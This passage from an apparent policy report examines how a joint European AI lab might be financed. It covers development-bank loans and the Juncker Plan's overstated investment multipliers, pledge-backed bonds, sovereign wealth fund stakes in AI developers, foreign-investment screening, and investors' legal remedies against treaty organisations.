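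The EU tried this on a large scale from 2015 with the European Fund for Strategic Investments, the main part of the "Juncker Plan" to revive investment after the financial crisis. The fund's 21 billion euros of public backing consisted of a 16-billion guarantee from the EU budget and 5 billion of the EIB's own money. Planners expected each euro of backing to support 3 euros of financing from the EIB and its subsidiary, the European Investment Fund, and each euro of that financing to be part of 5 euros of total investment. This would produce 63 billion of financing and 315 billion of investment. (The European Court of Auditors' *European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2019) gives the original estimate of the financing as 61 billion.) The EU later raised the backing to 33.5 billion and the target to 500 billion, and the EIB reported 503 billion of investment by the end of 2022.

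The European Court of Auditors estimates in *The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025) that this total was €131 billion too high. The largest error, €77 billion, came from counting money that banks and investment funds had received but not yet passed on to companies. Another €46 billion belonged to other EU programmes. The rest came mostly from cancelled loans and out-of-date figures.

The method could also credit the EIB with mobilising more investment per euro of backing when it lent less. In one infrastructure project that the European Court of Auditors examined in 2019, the bank first approved a loan for about 29 per cent of the cost. When it signed, its share had fallen to about 9 per cent, because investors already in the project had made up the difference. The EIB still counted the whole project as investment mobilised by its support, at about 53 euros for each euro of backing.

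The auditors also asked 86 borrowers and other direct partners whether they had needed the support. Twenty-seven, or 31 per cent, said they could have financed the project fully from other sources, and nearly all of them chose the EIB because it was cheaper. The other 59 said that without the support their project would not have happened, or would have been smaller or later. Borrowers who have just received public support have some reason to say they needed it, so the true share of unnecessary loans may be higher.

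*Auditors say Commission and EIB exaggerated benefits of the Juncker Plan* (Science|Business, 2019) reported that the EIB's president disputed the auditors' methods and that the Commission said they lacked "the full picture". The auditors do credit the fund with contributing substantially to investment. It helped the EIB quadruple its yearly higher-risk financing between 2014 and 2017, and most of the banks and funds the auditors questioned for their 2025 report found it useful.

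Removing the overstatement reduces the 503 billion euros to 372 billion. If 31 per cent of that investment would have happened anyway, about 257 billion remains, or a little under 8 euros for each euro of backing instead of 15. This is only a rough estimate, because it applies a survey of large projects to the whole programme. The fund was also cheap for taxpayers. By the end of 2023, it had drawn 309 million euros from the EU guarantee, about 1 per cent of the 26 billion available. Losses may still rise, since some operations run until 2080, but so few claims also suggest that many of the loans were not very risky.

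Multipliers depend heavily on which public money is counted. For 2025 the European Investment Bank reports 100 billion euros of financing and about 350 billion of investment supported, a ratio of 3.5. It also says its 22 billion of paid-in capital has mobilised around 6 trillion since 1958, a ratio of more than 270. Much of the investment counted in such ratios is borrowed money that a project's customers eventually repay, and an AI lab may have few customers in its first years. Applying the Juncker Plan's ratio of 15 to Juijn and colleagues' 31.5-billion budget for a European lab would suggest that the lab needs only 2.1 billion of public money, which may therefore be too low.

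### What a bank would need from a lab

The European Investment Bank's treaty mission is to finance viable projects that serve EU policy, so it would first ask how the lab would repay a loan. Income from government contracts for computing time could repay a loan for the data centres, but not one for the research.

Cheap credit also helps much less with chips than with buildings. The table shows the yearly payment on a 5 billion euro loan, repaid in equal instalments, at a development bank's rate of perhaps 3 per cent and a commercial rate of 6 per cent.

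| What the loan pays for | At 3% | At 6% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power supply, over 20 years | €336 million | €436 million | 23% |
| Chips, over 4 years | €1,345 million | €1,443 million | 7% |

Development banks' main advantages are low rates and long repayment periods, which matter most for assets that last for decades. When a loan lasts only as long as the chips it pays for, interest is a small part of each payment, so a low rate helps less.

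Chips are also poor security unless the borrower repays quickly. If a lab buys chips for 1 billion euros and they lose a third of their value each year, they will be worth about 444 million after two years. If the lab borrowed 700 million and repays it evenly over four years, it will owe 350 million by then, which the bank could recover by selling the chips. If it repays over eight years, it will still owe 525 million, and a sale would leave the bank about 81 million short.

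The bank would also need permission to lend for the lab's purposes. In March 2025 the EIB stopped requiring that military and police equipment and infrastructure in the EU also have a civilian use. It can now finance drones, radars, cybersecurity and military buildings there, but it still excludes weapons and ammunition. A lab that developed cyber defences in France could probably qualify, while one that trained a model to guide missiles probably could not. The civilian requirement still applies outside the EU, so a site in Canada or Japan might need another lender.

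These rules can change fast when governments want them to. Until May 2024, the European Investment Bank required security and defence projects to earn more than half of their expected revenue from civilian use. In 2025, security and defence financing made up nearly 5 per cent of the bank's EU operations, according to its *2025 Activity Report*.

### Loans, guarantees, venture debt and shares

A development bank can offer more than ordinary loans, and each instrument suits a different part of a lab.

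| Instrument | Where it could fit | What the bank relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term loan | Land, buildings, power supply | Purchase contracts and the assets themselves |
| Guarantee to other lenders | Chips that a private company buys | A large spread of borrowers, or a treasury behind it |
| Venture debt | Small companies that supply the lab | The borrower's growth |
| Shares, through investment funds | Companies that sell products based on the lab's models | A profitable sale of the shares |

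Venture debt is a loan to a young company that has little income or property to offer as security. The lender usually receives a high interest rate, a payment linked to the company's later value, or both. The company avoids selling voting shares right away, but the loans are usually small, often tens of millions of euros. Lenders also expect shareholders, which in a joint lab would be the governments, to put in more money if the company struggles.

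The lab could also issue a hybrid bond, like the one the EIB bought from an energy company under the Juncker Plan. The company repays such a bond only after repaying its other lenders and can postpone interest for longer than on a normal loan, so half of the bond counted as equity when others assessed the company's debt burden. The lab would get funding somewhat like share capital but without an ordinary vote attached. However, the EIB could accept the risk because the energy company already had a large business.

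### What the EIB has done for AI so far

On 4 December 2025 the Commission and the EIB Group signed a memorandum under which the bank advises companies on turning their AI gigafactory proposals into projects that lenders will finance. According to ERA Portal Austria's *EC and EIB sign Memorandum of Understanding to support AI Gigafactories* (2025), this would pave the way for "potential EIB co-financing", so the bank promised no particular sum. Armangau's *European Investment Bank Group backs Commission's AI gigafactory plan* reports that private investors were to supply about 70 per cent of the money. Any loan would depend partly on governments' purchases of computing time, for which 18 states had pledged about 3 billion euros by the summer of 2026, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*.

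The bank's larger programme for technology in general, TechEU, offers 70 billion euros in shares, loans and guarantees from 2025 to 2027. It is meant to generate at least 250 billion of investment, according to the European Investment Fund's *EIB Group increases 2025 financing ceiling to record €100 billion* (2025). The 2024 budget for a European lab would take up 45 per cent of the 70 billion, which must also cover critical raw materials and digital infrastructure.

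The European Tech Champions Initiative shows that an announced total can far exceed the money committed. The European Investment Bank (EIB) and six governments started it in 2023 to invest in very large venture funds, which then buy shares in fast-growing European companies. In July 2026 the EIB's *Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders* (2026) announced an expansion, supported by all 27 governments, that could mobilise "up to €80 billion". The first sums from named investors followed in November. TechCentral.ie and The Brussels Times both report that institutional investors, including Banco Santander and the Dutch pension manager APG, said they intended to put more than €8 billion into growing companies. Seven governments and the EIB Group had committed around €2 billion.

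| Stage | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment, July 2026 | up to €80 billion | Hoped for |
| Institutional investors, November 2026 | more than €8 billion | Intended |
| Seven governments and the EIB Group, November 2026 | around €2 billion | Committed |

Committed money was therefore about a fortieth of the July total. More governments plan to join once they finish their national procedures, and funds of this kind raise money in stages, so the small share is not a failure. But a joint lab that had to order chips could spend only the committed money, shown in the last line of the table.

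Even fully funded, the initiative would suit a lab badly. Its average investment is meant to be 200 million euros, so it would take 35 such investments to cover the 7 billion of non-hardware costs in the plan by Juijn and colleagues. Fund managers also make their profit by selling shares, and they would have no obvious buyer for shares in a lab that governments intend to keep. The funds could more easily back private companies that build products on the lab's models, which would bring the lab customers.

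### Selling bonds against pledges

Governments can also raise money early by selling bonds against their future payments. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) has done this for vaccines since 2006. Britain, France and other donors made legally binding pledges to pay it fixed sums over many years. IFFIm sells bonds and passes the proceeds to Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. IFFIm then repays the bondholders with the donors' yearly payments. Its first bond raised 1 billion dollars. The World Bank manages IFFIm's finances.

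If a lab's members together pledged 2 billion euros a year for 15 years, those payments would be worth about 24 billion today at an interest rate of 3 per cent. A similar facility might sell bonds for 20 billion and keep the rest as a margin against late payment. The members would still pay the full 30 billion over time. The bonds would let the lab spend taxpayers' money sooner but, unlike a loan that customers repay, would bring no new money into the project in the long run.

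Spending sooner makes sense for vaccines, because a child vaccinated this year stays protected for years and the disease has fewer chances to spread. A lab could make a similar case if starting early at the frontier were worth much more than starting late. But chips bought in the first year would be worn out by the fifth, when the members would still owe 20 billion euros and the lab would need new chips. Pledges of four or five years would better match the life of the hardware, but would raise much less.

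IFFIm appealed to donors partly because they could record their pledges as spending year by year instead of adding the whole sum to their debt at once. Statisticians might not allow this for a lab that the governments making the pledges own and control. The bonds would also be no safer than the governments behind them. IFFIm's credit rating fell after its largest donors' ratings did.

IFFIm's donors may pay slightly less if recipient countries fall far behind on their debts to the International Monetary Fund. Investors can estimate that risk from decades of records. They would have no such records for a clause that let a lab's members stop paying if its models proved dangerous, so they would demand much higher interest or refuse to buy the bonds.

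### Lenders' conditions

None of these lenders would ask for a vote on which model to train, but a development bank would have the same power over a struggling borrower as a commercial lender, and would add policy conditions of its own. The EIB takes security, writes protective clauses into its loans and applies environmental and social standards to the projects it finances. Its weapons exclusion could apply for the life of the loan, so governments that later wanted a military version of a model might have to repay early or negotiate. They could limit this by having a separate company borrow for the buildings and power supply, since most of the conditions would then apply to that company and not to the lab's research.

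An EIB loan would also involve governments that had not joined the lab. If ten EU countries founded it, the other 17 would still share the bank's losses, and their representatives would take part in approving the loan. Any of them could refuse a further increase in the bank's lending limit.

Holders of pledge-backed bonds would have the least reason to interfere with the lab, because their claim would be on the member governments and not on the lab's income. They would receive the same payments even if the lab shut down a profitable model for safety reasons. The members, however, would lose some freedom. A government that left in protest at an unsafe release would still owe its share of the bonds, so it could no longer put pressure on the others by threatening to stop repaying money the lab had already spent.

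## What do sovereign wealth funds want from AI investments?

Development banks could lend for a lab's buildings, but its research needs investors who can afford to lose their whole investment. Sovereign wealth funds already buy shares in frontier AI developers. They have a lot of money and can wait for returns, because they invest a country's oil income or foreign reserves and have no depositors who might ask for their money back. According to ServerNews' *OpenAI готовит крупнейший в своей истории раунд финансирования на $50 млрд*, the seven largest Gulf funds invested a record 126 billion dollars in 2025, or 43 per cent of what state funds invested worldwide. A year of Leicht's lab would cost almost exactly as much, so even these seven funds together could pay for it only by making no other investments.

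Each sovereign wealth fund is owned by a state. A pension fund that dislikes a lab's decision can complain, sue or sell. A state can also raise the matter with the member governments' foreign ministries, and it may have gas contracts or military bases to bargain with. It may also want things from the lab that a pension fund has no use for, such as chips or data centres on its own soil.

### Passive and strategic funds

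Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is the usual example of a passive state investor. It holds roughly 2 trillion dollars and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, but its rules limit it to 10 per cent of the votes in any one company. The fund votes its shares and refuses to own some companies on ethical grounds, but it does not ask companies for favours to Norway. It may buy unlisted shares only if the company intends to list, so it could not invest in a lab that governments meant to keep off the stock exchange.

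Most state investors in AI developers come from Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Singapore. Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024 to invest in AI. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) names the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as MGX's partners, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as its chair. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that he also controls G42. One official therefore oversees the fund, the company that builds the country's largest AI data centres, and much of the country's security policy. MGX calls itself a private firm and invests outside investors' money as well as Abu Dhabi's. Its first fund raised 49 billion dollars from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe.

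Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) works partly through Humain, which builds data centres and an Arabic-language model. *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026) reports that the state-controlled oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49 per cent of Humain on 1 November 2026, while PIF kept the other 51 per cent. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) describes Humain's plans for a stock-market listing and billions in new outside capital while the kingdom is restraining public spending. A joint lab that approached PIF would compete with PIF's own company.

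The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) sees language models as infrastructure, like mobile networks, according to a person familiar with its thinking cited in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025). Singapore's two large state investors are GIC, which manages the country's foreign reserves, and Temasek, which owns stakes in many of the country's biggest companies.

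### Stakes in the American developers

MGX and the Japanese investor SoftBank took part in OpenAI's funding round of November 2026, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026) reported that UAE funds had discussed investing up to 10 billion dollars between them a few weeks earlier. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes agreements on energy, investment and government use of AI that OpenAI signed in Abu Dhabi while Gulf funds were discussing the round. The fund and the customer belong to the same government, so neither side can easily treat the two negotiations as separate, but the timing doesn't show that the money bought the agreements, since OpenAI gains customers from them.

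MGX has made more from Anthropic, whose shares it bought in several rounds and again in the public offering. Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX's unrealised gain was about 20 billion dollars on 19 November. GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's 30-billion-dollar round in February, at a valuation of 380 billion dollars (GIC, 2026). Before the listing, Reuters reported in The Standard that investors expected a valuation of 1.5 trillion. At that valuation, GIC's February shares would have more than tripled in value in nine months, even allowing for the new shares Anthropic had issued since.

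Humain invested 3 billion dollars in Elon Musk's xAI and became "a significant minority shareholder", according to Semafor's *Saudi's HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Humain's shares have since become shares in SpaceX, which merged with xAI. Humain and xAI also plan to build a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia and deploy the Grok chatbot across the kingdom.

None of these investors has announced a board seat at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Most of what they got besides shares came from separate agreements with the companies or the US government.

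### Data centres and chips

The UAE's largest benefit came from a May 2025 agreement with the United States. It allowed the UAE to buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth of them for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. That yearly limit exceeds the 400,000 chips that Juijn and colleagues wanted for their whole European lab. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, with each side matching the other's spending. It also pledged to invest 1.4 trillion dollars in the United States over ten years. That is 140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's yearly output of about 540 billion (Fortune, 2025).

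The United States issued the chip licences in stages. According to a US official cited in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), it approved the first ones only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest an equal amount in America. The chips covered by those licences went to American companies operating in the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* later announced approvals for G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each.

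Many of the UAE's chips should go to Stargate UAE, a 30-billion-dollar computing cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It will draw 1 gigawatt when complete, and the partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The cluster is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, and The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that the rest exists only as plans. In March Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a possible target. Officials have since been reworking the campus into a network of smaller sites, perhaps some underground. The change would cost more and could slow large training runs. A joint lab that offered an investor state a data centre would expose its own models to similar risks.

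A campus at Fouju, near Paris, is a closer model for a joint lab because a European state owns part of it. MGX, Nvidia, Mistral and the French public investment bank Bpifrance announced the venture, now called Campus AI, in 2025 (École Polytechnique, *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture*). The partners planned 1.4 gigawatts at Fouju, then in June 2026 raised the goal to 3 gigawatts across France, with a second site. President Macron put the cost of the expansion at 7.5 billion euros (ChannelNews, *Campus AI double son objectif de capacité en France à 3 GW*), but Semafor gives that figure as the total investment.

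Mistral is a shareholder and the first customer, with priority access to the computing. It has reserved 96 megawatts, which it expects to use from early 2028, and may take up to 200 megawatts. That is at most a seventh of the Fouju site's planned capacity, so the owners will need other customers. Electricity also limits how fast the site can grow. The French grid operator RTE (2026) has agreed to supply 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 before the end of 2029. MGX gets a long-lived asset in Europe, and the UAE gets closer ties with France. The UAE's money pays for buildings and chips, where it poses less danger than it would in model development. But the partners have not announced how they divide the votes, and an owner of the only large computing site could put pressure on the lab that uses it.

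The AI Infrastructure Partnership, which MGX founded in 2024 with Microsoft and the American asset manager BlackRock, offers its investors fewer strategic benefits. In October 2025 the partnership, MGX and a BlackRock company agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about 40 billion dollars, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). The buyers have completed the purchase and committed another 5 billion dollars to expand the company. Temasek and Kuwait's state fund have also joined the partnership. These investors mainly receive rent from tenants in the Americas, much as they would from other commercial property.

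A joint lab could offer some of what these states obtained, but not all of it.

| What the states obtained | Where | Could a joint lab offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains with no cap | MGX and GIC in Anthropic | Only by giving up a capped return |
| Advanced chips | American licences for the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Only with Washington's consent |
| Data centres at home | Stargate UAE; Humain's plan with xAI | Yes, but its models might then run outside member states |
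| AI for public services | OpenAI in Abu Dhabi; Grok in Saudi Arabia | Yes, if the members allow it |
| A business partnership | GIC's services firm with Anthropic | Yes |

In May, GIC and Anthropic launched a services firm that helps other businesses adopt AI (GIC, 2026). Even GIC, an investor with few strategic aims, therefore wanted more than shares.

### What happened to Iran's stake in Eurodif

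In the 1970s Iran bought into a joint venture for a dangerous technology, uranium enrichment, because it wanted the product, but it never received any. France led the venture, Eurodif, a company founded in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden to build an enrichment plant in southern France. Sweden withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over Sweden's 10 per cent stake, which it held through 40 per cent of a Franco-Iranian company that owned a quarter of Eurodif. The Shah's government also lent 1 billion dollars for the plant's construction, and another 180 million in 1977. In return, Iran could buy a tenth of the output.

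After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped its payments and then asked for its loan back. When it later wanted the uranium, France refused to deliver any. The dispute dragged on through the 1980s, while pro-Iranian groups held French hostages in Lebanon, and France began repaying the loan in 1986. The two governments settled in 1991, bringing total repayments to about 1.6 billion dollars. That was a return of only about 2 per cent a year on the original loans, far below inflation, although the settlement also covered French companies' claims over cancelled contracts. Iran kept its shares but had no right to enriched uranium.

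The founders of Eurodif kept control of the technology, as the governments behind Urenco did. Iran's shares in Eurodif could not protect its right to enriched uranium, because the French government controlled delivery. The founders' control led to a decade of conflict between France and Iran, and Iranian officials still cite Eurodif as proof that their country must enrich its own uranium rather than rely on foreign suppliers. An investor state that remembers the case would prefer chips on its own soil to promised access to a lab abroad. Washington's June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models would have worried such an investor because a foreign government again controlled access.

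If a joint lab promises model access to an investor state, its treaty should specify when the members may withdraw that access and what they would owe if they did. Iran had no such terms and had to negotiate for twelve years.

### Do the funds behave commercially?

The funds say that they do. MGX describes its strategy as "disciplined investments", according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors* (2026). It owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which compete with each other, and an investor trying to steer one developer would have little reason to back its rivals. (The UAE also gains from this spread, because it will have a relationship with whichever company wins.)

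An older case supports the funds' argument better. In November 2007 the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put 7.5 billion dollars into the American bank Citigroup. It agreed to own no more than 4.9 per cent and to take no part in managing the bank. The financial crisis wiped out most of the investment, and the fund took its complaint to commercial arbitration, where it lost in 2011. The fund acted as a private investor would, even though its owner, the Abu Dhabi government, was an important American ally.

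Academic evidence is less favourable to the funds. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), by Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson, examined 1,018 purchases of listed shares by sovereign funds. Share prices rose less when a sovereign fund bought in than when a comparable private investor did. This gap was larger when funds took board seats, and when funds under strict government control bought larger stakes. Over the next three years, the companies' sales growth and return on assets fell. *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013), by Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar, found that funds with politicians involved in their decisions were much more likely to invest at home. They also tended to buy into highly priced industries whose valuations then fell.

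Both studies cover deals made in ordinary industries before the AI boom, so they cannot show how MGX will behave. But they suggest that a joint lab should refuse board seats to a fund whose chair is a national security adviser.

Critics also worry about unspoken pressure from funds. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, then changed its mind. In a July 2025 memo to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for taking purely financial investment from the region. But he also warned that the mere prospect of money in later rounds could give investors soft power, and that the largest sums might come with other requests.

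### Rules for state investors

In 2008, a group of governments and their sovereign wealth funds, working with the International Monetary Fund, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct of 24 standards, the Santiago Principles. A fund that follows them publishes its purpose and explains how its government supervises it. It invests for financial reasons and does not use secret government information or improper influence to compete with private investors.

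Nobody can punish a fund that breaks the principles, because the funds assess their own compliance. The principles also allow a fund to invest for non-financial reasons if it discloses them in its investment policy. A fund that openly invests to win data centres for its country can therefore comply in full. A joint lab could put stricter versions of the principles into its share contracts, for example by requiring the investor's government to disclose every related agreement it makes with a member state.

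National screening laws carry more force. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can ask the President to block them. A foreign investor with no more than 10 per cent of the votes, held only as a passive investment, does not count as controlling the company. If the company works with critical technology, however, the committee can review a stake of any size that gives the investor one of three things:

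- access to technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- a say in decisions about the technology, other than by voting its shares

Some deals also require a filing before they close, for example when an investor in which a foreign government holds at least 49 per cent buys at least 25 per cent of the votes in such a company. A fund could buy a large non-voting stake without meeting this test, but the committee could still ask whether the fund controlled the company in practice.

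In the EU, each member state decides for itself whether to allow a foreign investment. A 2019 regulation sets common rules for screening direct investments, which create a lasting link with the company, but does not cover purely financial ones. It lets governments consider whether another state controls the investor. Germany reviews purchases by non-EU investors of 20 per cent or more of the votes in certain AI companies, and can also review smaller stakes that come with extra board seats or vetoes. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen investments in a common list of sensitive areas.

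National investment screening may not apply to a lab created by treaty, so its founders could write the three American tests into the treaty itself. The tests would keep an investor away from model weights and the boardroom, but they would not cover bargains made outside the share purchase. The UAE, for example, got its chips through an agreement with the US government, and that agreement would not have appeared in the terms of MGX's shares in OpenAI. An investor state could make a similar bargain with whichever member of a joint lab most needed its gas or money, and that member could then argue for the investor's interests within the lab. The treaty could require members to deal with investor states jointly, though private promises between governments would be hard to prevent.

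### A pooled fund with another manager

Governments can also put a manager between state investors and the lab. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, created such a manager, the IFC Asset Management Company, in 2009. Outside investors committed money to its funds, which bought stakes in companies alongside IFC. The fund managers chose the investments, and the outside investors received returns without dealing directly with the companies. IFC also invested its own money, including about $200 million of a $1 billion fund for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean. Other investors in that fund included Azerbaijan's state oil fund, the Korea Investment Corporation, the Dutch pension manager PGGM and the United Nations staff pension fund. By 2018 the company managed about $10 billion in a dozen funds. IFC has since absorbed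 it.

A similar fund for a joint lab could hold non-voting shares and deny its investors access to technical information. American rules already let a foreign state invest in a fund run by an American manager without a review of each purchase, provided that the state cannot control the fund or its decisions and does not see companies' technical secrets.

The IFC funds had two advantages that a lab's fund would lack. They invested in many companies, so one failure did little harm, whereas a lab's fund would hold a single investment. Their investors also trusted IFC to find good deals in countries the investors did not know well, but sovereign funds already know the frontier AI developers and can buy their shares directly.

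Pooling would also remove most of the extra benefits that strategic funds seek. Norway's fund might accept that, but its rules bar it from unlisted companies with no plan to list. Abu Dhabi would probably object, because it has become a fund manager itself. MGX's first fund is nearly five times the total that the IFC company managed in 2018, and it gives Abu Dhabi relationships with developers that a passive investor in someone else's fund would not have.

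## What would investors demand, and what would it cost the governments?

Investors who give up their votes will look for protection elsewhere in the contract. A joint lab's founders could expect eight main demands, and investors would usually trade one for another. For instance, a fund with a guarantee will accept a lower return.

| Demand | Why investors want it | What it costs the governments |
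|---|---|---|
| Higher return | They cannot stop decisions that lose them money | A smaller share of any profits |
| Priority in the waterfall | The surplus may be too small to pay everyone | They recover their own money last |
| Floor or guarantee | The lab may earn nothing | Treasuries pay if it fails |
| Committed purchases | Forecasts of demand are unreliable | Members pay for computing they may not need |
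| Early access to models | To some companies and states, the product is worth more than dividends | More people can misuse or steal a new model |
| Information | Without it they cannot value their stake or prove a breach of contract | Secrets may leak |
| A way to sell | The governments may refuse every buyer | They may have to buy the stake themselves |
| Protection against changed rules | The members can rewrite the treaty | Compensation when policy changes |

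Investors can get a higher return by paying less for their shares. If shares without a vote sell at a 10 per cent discount, one that would have earned 15 per cent a year over eight years earns about 16.5 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against public benefit could also lead some investors to discount its stock. Any discount was small enough for Anthropic to raise a record sum in November, but its shareholders have no cap on their gains.

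Even the strongest AI developers have to promise purchases in advance. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, under contracts that run into 2029. That is about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is available. Anthropic's revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, though it has grown a lot since. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth could push the company into default, because its customers pay for what they use while many of its computing costs are fixed. A joint lab's members could cover such a shortfall from taxes, so suppliers would want the members to sign the contracts along with the lab.

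Early access conflicts with safety if investors receive a model before the lab has finished testing it. The governments could instead promise investors first access after testing, and provide the model as an online service so that nobody outside the lab holds a copy. Investors' demand for information is easier to meet, because they mainly need audited accounts and prompt notice of delays, and an independent engineer can certify technical progress without showing them the research.

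Investors in a data centre have less need for a way to sell their stakes than investors in a lab. If the centre repays them in instalments over five years, they can wait. A shareholder in the lab may receive nothing for a decade and will want a buyer much sooner.

### Suing a treaty organisation

These promises are worth little unless investors can enforce them. Investors can sue an ordinary company, but treaty organisations usually have immunity from lawsuits, which stops one member's courts from interfering with a body that belongs to all the members.

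The leading American case on the immunity of international organisations concerns a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. The World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation (IFC) lent 450 million dollars for the plant in 2008, and the IFC's own audit later criticised its supervision of the project. In 2015 local farmers and fishermen sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters, over pollution from the plant. The lower courts dismissed the case because they thought international organisations had almost complete immunity.

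The US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019, reproduced by FindLaw) that international organisations are not immune from lawsuits over certain commercial activities. A 1945 American law gives them the same immunity as foreign governments, and the Court read this to mean the immunity governments have now, not the nearly complete immunity they had in 1945. Stephen Breyer, dissenting, warned that the ruling would expose bodies whose main work is arguably commercial, such as development banks, to lawsuits. A lab that sold access to its models would be more plainly commercial than a development bank.

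The farmers still lost, because the commercial exception requires a link with the United States and the D.C. Circuit's *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021) held that the core of their complaint was harmful conduct in India. The Supreme Court declined to rehear the case in April 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. After seven years, no court had decided whether the IFC was at fault.

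The IFC's founding treaty provides that "actions may be brought against" it, but the D.C. Circuit (2017) had already ruled that this did not waive the IFC's immunity to the farmers' suit. The court's test, which dates from a 1983 case against the World Bank, is whether the other party would have refused to deal with the organisation without a right to sue. The court's examples, quoted by the legal blog Letters Blogatory, include creditors and bondholders. A joint lab's lenders would probably qualify, but it is less certain that its other business partners would. In a dispute over the Inter-American Development Bank's sanctions procedures, the plaintiffs argued that letting courts review the procedures would encourage private investment. According to Justia's *Noah Rosenkrantz v. Inter-American Development Bank* (2022), the court accepted that this was at least arguable but found no waiver.

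Investors also cannot be sure that the general law on immunity will stay the same. The Supreme Court described the 1945 law as a default rule. A founding treaty can give an organisation more immunity, as those of the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund do, and the US President can give it less. In the 1970s a President withheld some privileges from Intelsat. A lab based outside the United States would depend mainly on the law of its host country.

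Investors would therefore want an arbitration clause like the one that the private shareholders of the Bank for International Settlements relied on. Supreme, a company that supplied fuel to NATO, had contracts that named neither a court nor an arbitrator, according to Conflict of Laws' *The SHAPE v Supreme Litigation*. A later agreement let it take its remaining claims only to a working group of people affiliated with NATO. A Dutch court at first agreed to hear its suit because it had no reasonable alternative. Kelley Drye's *Dutch Courts Give Judgment on Immunities of NATO Supreme Headquarters* notes that the court contrasted this with a similar contract with another company, which named the International Chamber of Commerce, a leading arbitration body. NATO's headquarters appealed, so the ruling was not final. In a separate ruling, a Dutch court upheld NATO's immunity from seizure of its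 assets, so a supplier in this position could win its claim and still be unable to collect the money.

A joint lab could reassure investors by putting money for possible awards in an account at a commercial bank and letting the tribunal order payment from it. The governments should limit the tribunal to awarding money. If it could order the lab to resume training or release a model, investors could use arbitration to gain control that they don't have as shareholders. Some evidence about a dangerous model would be secret, so the parties may have to choose arbitrators with security clearance.

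### After the money is spent

Investors have the most bargaining power before they commit their money. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a multinational company can demand good terms from a government while it is still free to invest elsewhere. Once the company has built a mine or a factory it cannot move, the government can raise taxes or impose new conditions. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

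Suppose a company spends 5 billion dollars on a data centre because a joint lab has offered to rent it for five years at 1.3 billion a year after running costs, or 6.5 billion in total. When the centre is ready, the best offer from another tenant is 800 million a year. The governments can now cut the rent to 900 million, and the company will still do better to accept than to find another tenant, even though it will recover only 4.5 billion of the 5 billion it spent. The more the company has adapted the building to the lab's security rules, the less it can earn from anyone else and the further the governments can cut the rent.

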